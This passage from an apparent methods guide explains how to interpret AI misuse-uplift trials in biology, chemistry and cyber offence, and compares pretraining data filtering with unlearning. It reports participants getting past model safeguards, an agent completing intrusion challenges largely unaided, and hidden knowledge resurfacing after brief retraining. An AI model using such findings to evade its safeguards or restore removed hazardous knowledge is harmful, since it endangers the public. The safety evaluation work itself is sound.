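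Suppose the margin is five percentage points. Different intervals then support different conclusions:

| Interval for the difference, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 6 to 14 | The model provides material uplift |
| 1 to 4 | The model helps, but by less than the margin |
| 1 to 8 | The model helps, perhaps by more than the margin |
| −3 to 3 | Any uplift is smaller than the margin |
| −8 to 9 | The trial can't settle whether there is uplift |

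The second row shows why a statistically significant effect isn't enough to count as material uplift. A very large trial can detect a real effect that is too small to matter, so the effect must also pass a size threshold fixed before the study.

For Active Site's primary outcome, the 90% interval has an upper end of about 5.4 points, calculated by the method the team used for its 95% interval. The trial would have narrowly failed an equivalence test with a margin of five points and passed one with a margin of ten. But a margin chosen now would prove little, because anyone who has seen the result can pick one just above 5.4. The team designed the trial to detect a benefit from the models, not to rule one out.

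The margin should depend on how bad the harm would be and how many people might attempt it. An uplift of five percentage points might be tolerable for petty fraud but not for a weapon that could kill thousands. A smaller margin requires a larger trial. If 5% of people succeed with or without the model, a trial needs about 235 people per group to have 80% power to show that uplift is below five points, and nearly 1,500 per group to show that it is below two.

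### What ten people can show

In *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues reported a pilot with ten participants at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They put more weight on describing in detail what the participants did than on statistical power.

There is a good case for running a small study. Researchers who watch ten people closely can see where each one gets stuck, which answers they misread and when they stop trusting the model. A success rate leaves out these details, and without them organisers may spend a large budget on a badly chosen task. A small study can also establish that something is possible, since one novice's success is enough to show that novices can sometimes succeed.

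But, like Reflection AI's trial, a study of this size can't show that something is rare. If the true rates were 10% with the model and 5% without it, a study with five people in each group would have no successes in either group nearly half the time.

Larger trials can also collect descriptive evidence. Active Site's chat transcripts revealed the problem with wrong materials in cloning, which its success rates did not show. But someone has to read the transcripts, and METR's account lists finding the bad advice in hundreds of pages as an unsolved practical problem. A sensible programme would observe a few people closely to design the task and estimate its difficulty, then run a large trial to measure the effect. The first stage alone can't give a developer a useful upper limit on uplift.

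### Why real uplift may be larger or smaller

Even a large, well-run trial may misjudge how much a model would help outside the laboratory. It may understate uplift if the participants have had little practice using models. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. A trial may also take place before other companies have built tools that make a new model easier to use, which can take months.

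Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. This is weak evidence that practice doesn't matter, because the trial did not randomly assign how much each person used them. People who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching.

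The direction of the other biases is less obvious. A determined attacker would probably work harder than a paid student, and might learn to get better answers from the model, which would increase uplift, or find the same answers without it, which would reduce uplift. Participants in both of Active Site's groups had to work without asking anyone for advice. For someone with a knowledgeable friend, the model might add less than it did in the trial.

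A time limit can also bias the result in either direction. If eight weeks is too short for almost anyone, both groups fail and the model appears useless, even if it would have helped over six months. But if the model only saves time, a deadline can make it look as if people couldn't have succeeded without it.

Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory. Without one, they might have failed whatever the model knew, so the trial may overstate how often a model's help would lead to success in practice. But participants also did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain supplies, which a model might have helped them do. They also did the tasks as separate exercises, so the trial did not test whether a model helps people combine them into one project.

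Finally, the model can change during the trial. Paskov and colleagues describe nine problems, and this is the only one they consider specific to language models. One practitioner noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches some participants before others, people in the same group no longer receive the same treatment. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison remains fair but measures the effect of a changing model. Developers can prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version for the length of the study.

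Active Site instead added new models as they came out. GPT-5 arrived with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the results mostly reflect older models and are even weaker evidence about models released since. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run before each release. METR adds that this is safe only when a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which rules out open-weight models.

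### Reporting the result

Readers can't judge a trial's design unless the organisers report it. One practitioner complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project.

STREAM, a reporting standard, addresses this problem. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers six topics: the threat that a test is relevant to, how the test was built and graded, how testers brought out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people performed, and what the developer concluded. Most items have separate criteria for minimum and full compliance. The standard applies only to reporting, so a developer could comply fully while describing a poor test.

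Developers reporting a trial with people should identify the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during testing. They should state what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, including the margin, and whether they registered this in advance. They should also report any notable disagreement about what the results mean, and how long they allowed for interpreting them before release. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about it.

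The main standard covers question sets and similar tests of the model itself. It gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people, so it leaves out much of what can go wrong in one, such as participants dropping out or the comparison group using AI. The medical standard CONSORT covers randomisation and dropouts. Kelly and colleagues adapt such rules to AI in a set of 33, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

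Their most immediately useful suggestion is a template for the main conclusion. It has blanks for the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its interval, the outcome, the comparison and the study's length, followed by a statement of where the result may not apply. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond the evidence. For example, Reflection AI's conclusion about material uplift doesn't specify the comparison.

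## Reading trials that score plans, answers and cyber tasks

Active Site's trial was unusual because its participants did real laboratory work. Most misuse trials measure a proxy, which is easier to score and should indicate how well a real attempt would go. Participants may answer questions about biology, write a plan for experts to mark, or break into a practice computer network. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that biology studies have generally tested whether AI helps people develop hypothetical plans, although hands-on skill is one of the main barriers for novices.

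Researchers use proxies because they can't let anyone carry out a real attack, and even a harmless imitation can take months and cost nearly two million dollars, as Active Site's did. A written plan takes a day or two and can be scored even if it is incomplete, so a smaller trial can detect a difference. But that difference is only in scores, and researchers still have to show that better scores lead to more successful attempts.

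### From better scores to more successes

Suppose researchers collect novices' written plans for the pigment project and call a plan good if it names a solvent that works. 30% of novices write a good plan with internet search alone, and 60% do with the model. In earlier classes, 20% of novices with good plans finished the project, compared with 5% of those with poor plans. The researchers therefore predict that the model will raise the share of novices who finish from 9.5% to 14%.

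This assumes that a good plan helps a novice who got it from the model as much as it helped novices in earlier classes. But the earlier novices who found the solvent themselves may have been more careful, and careful people smudge fewer strips. If carefulness explains the whole difference, the model raises the share of good plans by 30 points without changing the success rate.

The proxy also has to test whatever usually stops people. A plan, for example, doesn't show whether its writer can do the bench work. And the scores have to rise in a range that affects whether plans work. If no plan that scores below 80 ever works, a rise from 20 to 40 doesn't make success more likely, but a rise from 78 to 82 could make it much more likely.

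Proxies can also miss real help. A novice at the bench can photograph a smudged strip and ask the model what went wrong, but a plan written beforehand can't reflect that help. So finding no uplift on a proxy doesn't rule out uplift in practice.

Researchers can check whether plan scores are a good proxy for success by scoring people's plans for a harmless task and then having the same people carry it out. If they also choose at random who gets to use the model, they can see whether access raises both the scores and the success rate.

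### When the model does better than its user

Proxy uplift can be large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 paper by researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, reported a gain for novices with an odds ratio of 4.16.

The 57 participants worked on eight sets of tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without models, typically on a single coding task.

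People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology task, on which they scored 0.534 and people without models scored 0.582, a difference that could be due to chance. The organisers had given everyone the published paper behind it, and they suspect the task therefore tested reading rather than the ability to find knowledge. If so, the models' advantage elsewhere came partly from supplying knowledge people couldn't find for themselves. But the task had other problems, including instructions that accidentally left out a required section.

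Novices with models also outscored experts working without models on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had an hour and a half or more.

The researchers also tested the models alone, and the models often scored higher than people using them. On questions about molecular biology techniques, people with models scored 0.253 and models alone scored 0.492. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 0.422 and 0.605. On questions about human pathogens, people with models scored 0.413, almost the same as the average model. People did clearly better than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but a few participants had found some of those questions online.

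On the sets where models did better alone, a participant who pasted each question into a good model and copied the answer would probably have beaten the average participant. Elicitation, the effort and skill used to get a model to show what it can do, therefore limited the measured uplift. According to their notes, 83% of participants with models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking is sensible, but novices may reject correct answers that they can't judge. The researchers found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

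A wrong answer from someone using a model doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. On 100 questions like those about molecular biology techniques, people with models would get about 25 right and the models alone about 49. At least 24 of the people's 75 wrong answers would then be on questions that the models could answer. In those cases, the user either didn't get the right answer out of the model or didn't believe it.

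Copying the model's answers would work less well outside a test, because a test question contains the relevant details and has a known answer, while a novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong and describe it. The model's score on its own, without a human, is a useful sign that participants left help unused, but it doesn't show how much an ideal user would achieve on a real project.

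The researchers also report that 89.6% of participants with models indicated no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The figure comes from largely automatic coding of what people wrote, so it includes anyone who had trouble but didn't mention it. The coding also recorded model refusals for 22% of participants in the condition without models, which suggests it was not very reliable.

### New plans and revised plans

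A written plan is closer to a real attempt than answers to separate questions, because its steps have to fit together. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early trials, which are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, RAND, a research organisation, compared plans from 15 teams, some with only the internet and others with the internet and a model from 2023, and found no significant difference (P = 0.64). The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

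Such trials remained rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported one, in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days on a plan. Gupta and colleagues list its results as uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. But a plan that scores 2.5 times as high isn't necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work.

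Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a far larger trial with 527 participants. (The group sizes they print add up to 531.) Participants wrote plans for a hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Except in the nuclear part, they had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not completed a degree in the subject. The trial had three groups:

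| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan using internet search | Revised it with the model |
| Control only | Wrote a plan using internet search | Did not take part |
| Treatment only | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

This design separates two kinds of help. Generative uplift is help with writing a new plan. The researchers measured it by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the first-day plans written without the model. Revisionist uplift is help with improving an existing plan. They measured it by comparing the crossover group's second-day scores with its first-day scores.

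The revision comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of extra time and rereading. The crossover group had the model on the second day, but it also had four more hours and a chance to reread its work, and nobody revised a plan without the model. If a novice's plan for the pigment project rises from 40 to 48 points on the second day, the model might account for all eight points or for none. A fourth group that revised its plans using only search would have helped to separate the two effects.

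Each plan's scores were based on four to six expert ratings. The experts did not know which plans involved the model, and staff had removed phrases that would reveal it. This blinding may have been imperfect, because models can change how people write. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, participants' responses were about 38 words longer with models and more often contained step-by-step lists. An expert might recognise this style, or mistake a longer answer for a more complete one.

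### Checking Amazon's positive result

Gupta and colleagues scored plans on measures such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. They count uplift on a measure as material if it is statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons and is at least 10% of the measure's range. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised plans. A domain shows material uplift if any one measure meets these conditions.

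| Domain | Plans involving the model | Expert-level ratings | Material uplift | Uplift described in the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No | Revised plans, on operational measures |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No | None |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes | New plans, on technical measures |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No | None |

The written results don't confirm that the radiological finding meets the rule. Gupta and colleagues report significant uplift for new radiological plans but don't mention an improvement in revised ones, which the rule also requires. Their main recommendation for this domain is to investigate the model's help with new plans. They add that in at least one domain, which they don't name, new and revised plans changed significantly in opposite directions. They also published a chart that marks a measure as passing only if both comparisons pass, so anyone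 who wants to rely on the radiological finding should first check how its measure is marked there.

The finding could matter for safety even if it fails the rule. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one way to do it, and a model that helps people write new plans is a concern whether or not it also improves old ones. The rule could therefore produce a reassuring result for a model that provides substantial help of one kind.

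The size test is also lenient because it uses the observed difference without accounting for its uncertainty. An estimate of 11 points with an interval from 2 to 20 would pass, although the true effect might be well under 10.

In response to the radiological result, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content moderation before wider deployment. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

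### Expert-level instruction without material uplift

In every domain, experts rated at least 19% of the sampled work done with the model as expert-level or better, well above the study's 10% threshold. Yet the study found material uplift in only one domain. Both results can be true because the ratings cover only work done with the model, while uplift depends on how much better that work was than the work of people who didn't have it.

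The chemical plans received the largest share of expert-level ratings, 69%, but showed no material uplift. Perhaps people using search found instructions that were nearly as good, or perhaps the model gave excellent instructions that novices couldn't turn into better plans. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because the experts didn't rate the internet-only plans on the same scale. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is a baseline capability and doesn't distinguish one domain from another.

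Their reliability test has no comparison group either. It compares the experts' average estimate of the chance that a plan would succeed in delivering a weapon with the share of past plots in which someone used one. Radiological plans averaged 23% and passed because their threshold was only 7%, based on 3 of 42 past plots. Chemical plans averaged 11% and failed against a threshold of 55%. If the thresholds had been swapped, the chemical plans would have passed and the radiological plans would have failed. The estimates are also only opinions, because nobody can test such a plan to check them.

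### A simulated cyberattack from start to finish

Researchers can simulate a cyberattack more fully than a biological one, because participants can break into a practice network that has real security flaws, and the trial can record whether they completed every step. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, which RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges that formed three attack chains, and half of the participants had AI tools.

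The trial found little evidence that AI helped people complete a whole attack. On the easiest attack chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical skills. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates for completing a chain were not statistically significant.

The 13-point contrast between 18 and 5 points is particularly uncertain, because it is a difference between two differences. If the trial had four equal groups of about 39 people, and about half of each group finished, its standard error would be about 16 points, which is larger than the contrast itself. Aguirre and colleagues are therefore right to call the evidence for greater uplift among novices limited.

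Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither speedup was statistically significant, and both figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI allowed some slower novices to finish, their times would count only in the group with AI, and the measured speedup would be too small.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Motivation may matter more outside a trial, where people haven't been recruited and can give up early. But people who get past the beginning may still fail later, so help at the start may not lead to more completed attacks.

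Models also refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured how much models with safeguards helped people.

A RAND follow-up soon changed the outlook considerably. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself. Using versions of Claude available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people intervened only a little, to deal with stalled processes.

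The follow-up doesn't show why the original participants failed, because it used newer models and ran them as agents instead of having them give advice in a chat. Researchers could separate these effects by running the older models as agents and giving people the newer models as chatbots. If the older models succeeded as agents, they must already have had enough knowledge, and the original participants' difficulty was in how they used it. If the older models failed, possible explanations would include a lack of knowledge and weaker planning.

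Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another had left on a target system, so at least one run didn't start from scratch. The practice systems had no defenders to detect and respond to intrusions, so the result shows what an agent can do against a vulnerable system that nobody is watching.

### Expert trials in system cards

Developers describe some of their trials in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic uses its trials to judge whether a model has crossed either of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known kinds of weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

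In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic describes a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. It reports that the model provided "significant uplift", but its account of the results gives no scores or statistical test for either group. With groups this small, a test that compares people's ranks can find a statistically significant difference only if the two groups' scores barely overlap.

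A biological trial in the same card had five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, though every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic mentions no teams without the model, so this uplift is the participants' own estimate of how much worse they would have done without it. Such an estimate is much weaker evidence than a measured comparison with teams that didn't have the model.

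The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might cross the higher threshold came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a method. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs, which Anthropic took to suggest that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

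But if all six pairs had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Nobody did the exercise without the model, so the results also can't show how large the specialists' advantage was to begin with.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) with two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. With so few pairs, a change in ranking is unsurprising. The similarity of the submissions is better evidence than the ranking that generalists using the model can come close to specialists using it, at least on this task.

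Experts also rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a 0. Because the chemists disagreed so much, the panel's overall verdict could easily depend on which three Anthropic asked.

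Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the higher threshold, citing weaknesses such as a lack of new ideas and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for relying heavily on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Results from a panel that small, like those from the ten-person trials, can't rule out that other experts would get further.

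### Whether to test novices or experts

Researchers differ on who counts as an expert. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with a completed degree in the relevant subject, while Anthropic described its trial of chemists with doctorates as a "non-expert" exercise. Readers comparing two results for "non-experts" should check who took part.

Gupta and colleagues argue for testing people with a little training. The test in most developers' safety policies is whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, and experts may already be able to do harm. They argue that people with no training are also a poor choice because they couldn't act on the instructions.

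The same researchers give a less convincing reason for leaving experts out, which is that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured uplift. In a randomised trial, both groups have that ability, so subtracting one group's results from the other's cancels it out. If experts already score near the top of the scale, including them is more likely to make uplift look smaller.

Trials should include experts because they may get more out of the same model than novices do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more capable help to users with more scientific expertise and more skill in using models, and that some of its procedures would need a trained chemist to carry out. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A trial limited to novices would miss this advantage. In its card for Claude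 Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged the uplift limited for people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up those with existing expertise.

RAND's larger estimate for novices is consistent with this, because help turns failure into success only for people who were already fairly close to succeeding. On an easy task, those people may be novices, since most skilled people finish without help. On a hard task, they are more likely to be experts, since novices may fail whatever help they get.

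Which group accounts for more of the extra successes also depends on how many people in each group try. Suppose that 1,000 novices and 100 trained chemists attempt a difficult version of the pigment project:

| | Success without the model | Success with the model | Risk ratio | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices | 1% | 3% | 3 | 20 |
| 100 chemists | 40% | 70% | 1.75 | 30 |

The model triples the novices' success rate, but the chemists account for more of the extra successes. If 5,000 novices tried, they would account for 100 extra successes, more than the chemists. The number of attempts has to come from a source other than a trial.

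The same gap in the model's knowledge can also matter for one group and not the other. If the model doesn't know the solvent, that may stop a novice but not a chemist who already knows it. The chemist may get stuck later if the model can't explain why two pigments won't separate, which makes no difference to a novice who never gets that far.

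## Removing knowledge from a model and supplying it again

None of the trials described so far varied the model's knowledge. The organisers gave people a finished model with gaps in its knowledge and could not tell which failures those gaps had caused. To find out, researchers need two models with a known difference in knowledge, which they can make by choosing each model's training data.

A removal test compares a model that has the knowledge with a similar model that lacks it because researchers withheld or deleted it. In the cleanest version, they train both models from scratch, with the same design and the same amount of text, but leave certain documents out of one model's training data. For the pigment project, they would leave out every page that discusses solvents for separating leaf pigments. Suppose the model trained on those pages names a working solvent in 80% of attempts, and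 the other model does so in 10%. The pages then account for the 70-point difference, because the models are otherwise alike.

A restoration test supplies the knowledge a model is missing. Like removal tests, it usually measures what the model can do on its own rather than what people achieve with it.

### Withholding documents before training

O'Brien and colleagues trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted some versions to lack knowledge of a kind of biology that is related to dangerous work but harmless enough to study openly. Experts had already collected 24,453 scientific papers on this kind of biology. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of them, and 6,178 terms remained after checks. A filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms.

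The strong filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak filter used a second, smaller model to check the documents flagged in the final phase and kept those it classified as harmless, which cut deletions in that phase to 4.96% of documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

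On a set of labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of the target papers, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were target papers. Such papers are much rarer on the web than in that set, so most of the text that the strong filter deleted was probably harmless.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
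| Hazard-related biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either biology test. The test in the second row never shows the model the four options together, so the model can't pick an answer by comparing them. The filters removed 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice test, but at least 84% of it on the second test. The filters therefore appear to have removed about half of the knowledge or nearly all of it, depending on how the questions are asked.

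O'Brien and colleagues also trained two versions with other combinations of the filters. All four filtered versions scored 6 to 12 points below the unfiltered one on both biology tests, so an unlucky training run probably doesn't explain the difference. The general tests showed no consistent loss. On one of them, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, scores ranged from 47% to 54% across the five models, and the unfiltered model did worst. Scores can evidently vary by several points for reasons unrelated to missing biology.

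Even the unfiltered model did not have much knowledge, which limited how much a filter could remove. The researchers trained it only until it reached 50% on the full public version of the biology test.

### Absent or only hidden

Developers can also try to delete knowledge from a model they have already trained, which researchers call unlearning. This is much cheaper than training a second model, and it lets researchers compare the original model with the altered one. But a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the knowledge needed to produce it.

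O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one such method, circuit breaking, which trains a model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal processing. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary tests. The researchers then trained the models further on general encyclopedia text unrelated to the missing biology. The models with circuit breaking soon did well on the biology questions again, while the filtered models did not improve. The new text could hardly have taught the answers, so the knowledge must have stayed in the models with circuit breaking.

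The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the withheld subject, or 305 million tokens, which is more than ten times what the methods applied after training could withstand.

An evaluator who uses an unlearned model as the model that lacks the knowledge may therefore be comparing accessible knowledge with hidden knowledge. The difference between the two models would then depend on how skilfully someone questions the unlearned model, and it could disappear after a routine update.

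### Supplying the knowledge in stages

Restoration tests are more informative when run as a series, starting with help that adds no knowledge and ending with help that changes the model.

| Help given to the model | If the capability appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | The model had the knowledge, so there was no gap, and a skilled user could get it too. | There may be a gap, or the testers may not have been skilled enough. |
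| The right documents | The gap was real, but it stops only users who don't have the documents. | The model lacks more than facts, for example the skill to apply them. |
| A search tool | The gap is unlikely to stop anyone who is online. | The information is hard to find or recognise, and a user may get stuck for the same reason. |
| Further training | The gap stops only users without the data, money or skill to retrain a model. | The gap would also stop users who can afford no more training than the testers gave. |

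At each stage the unfiltered model should get the same help as the filtered one, because help can improve any model. O'Brien and colleagues did this to check whether their filtered models scored lower only because they were unused to multiple-choice tests. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items, after removing any that might teach the missing biology. Both models improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed at just under ten, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

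At the second stage, the filtered models could find the answers in a passage they were given. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model mostly prevented this, so the two safeguards cover different weaknesses. But none of the combinations held up when a model was both trained further and given a passage.

A company that runs its own model could use this result by training the model on filtered data, then giving it a library of the withheld documents only when it is working for users the company trusts.

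The search stage is the least studied. O'Brien and colleagues gave the model the right passage, so they did not test whether it could find the passage itself. Suppose a filtered model names a working solvent in 10% of attempts without help, in 90% when it is given the right page, and in 40% when it has to search for the page. The model can use the page but often fails to find it. An evaluator who stopped at the second stage, where the page is supplied, would expect search to undo the filter almost completely. In fact, search raises the success rate by only 30 points, compared with 80 when the page is supplied.

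The effect on a user depends on how well the user searches. A novice who also finds the right page 40% of the time gains little from a model that can search and is no worse off for the gap, but one who finds the page only 5% of the time gains a lot.

### How much further training it takes

The fourth stage depends partly on cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filter of O'Brien and colleagues for less than $100 in computing. They treat 10,000 training steps as enough to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present the models as still resistant at that point. If the models are still resistant, the cost of one such run is only a lower limit. Either way, computing is not the main obstacle. O'Brien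 and colleagues think the main obstacle would be getting the data, and note that the papers and test questions they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to assemble.

However, someone who had collected thousands of the right papers would have the information and lack the time or training to make sense of it. Training the model further is therefore a good way to test how hard it is to restore the model's missing knowledge, but a poor imitation of a novice who doesn't know what to look for.

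Three studies from 2026 used harmless or proxy subjects to measure how hard it is to restore withheld knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, withheld medical knowledge from a model while trying to preserve its knowledge of biology. They suspected that deleting whole documents is wasteful, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, had learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. So they trained a classifier to mark individual medical tokens, then either hid those tokens from the model or left them in the text without training the model to predict them.

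Hiding the tokens worked far better than deleting documents for the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. The resulting model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. Both kinds of filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Another language model judged the token-filtered models' written answers to health questions to be at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

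Unlearning was again easier to reverse than hiding medical tokens. At the largest model size, an unlearned model started with a much worse score but recovered most of the deficit almost at once. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, it needed one-thirteenth as many tokens of further training as the model with hidden medical tokens.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether a developer can do more than withhold knowledge from a model. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training text, then used some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of further training each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of its size.

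| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the training needed for recovery by about 3 in the smallest model and about 20 in the largest. The amounts are still small, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's original training data. Every model recovered within the training that Glarou and Jaggi gave it. They used a gentler setting for the largest model, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

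These quantities are roughly 150 to 3,000 times smaller than the 305 million tokens of training that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted. The studies used different tests of whether a model had regained the knowledge, which probably explains much of the gap. A model may learn to predict the wording of medical papers well before it can answer hard questions about a subject.

One comparison in the same study shows that a test score alone can mislead as a measure of a model's ignorance. Glarou and Jaggi kept the records that guide each training update either separately for ordinary training and suppression or in one shared set. In a small model, the error on medical text increased more than 20 times as much with shared records as with separate ones, yet the two versions needed almost the same amount of training to recover.

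Suppression is also a less pure test of removal, because the model was trained on the documents, if only as examples of what not to predict. A difference between this model and an ordinary one therefore can't be attributed to missing text alone.

Maiwald and colleagues withheld viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. Researchers use these models to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. For mutations in viral proteins, the rank correlation between the largest model's predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.124, while predictions for other proteins were as good as before. However, only one family of viruses showed a clear loss on this task, so a developer who saw only the average might overestimate how much protection the filter gives for the other families.

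Restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing, not counting the work of finding the sequences, most of which are public. The study also tried further training on measurements from non-viral proteins only, which the filter had allowed. This closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the unfiltered model as it was before the extra training. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model. When both models received it, the gap between them shrank only from about 0.116 to 0.091, or by roughly a fifth.

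### What changes with model size

Filtering made more difference to larger models in both studies that tested it across a wide range of sizes. Rathi and Radford tested models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues tested models from 8 million to 3 billion. In the protein models, going from the smallest size to the largest raised the correlation for viral mutations by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. A removal test on a small model may therefore understate the same filter's effect on a large one.

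The filtered models still improved with size, so a filter that keeps a small model below some level of ability may not keep a larger one below it.

Evidence about how hard it is to undo a filter is less consistent. Larger protein models needed more computing to recover, both in total and as a share of their original training. In the language models, the share fell as size increased. With document filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's models needed about 0.006% of their original training at the smallest size and 0.0005% at the largest. The conflict is partly due to the designs, because the protein models were all trained on the same amount of data, while the larger language models were trained on more. All of these experiments used models much smaller than those people now use, so the trends are a guide to what to test next rather than a forecast.

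### Other reasons for a low score

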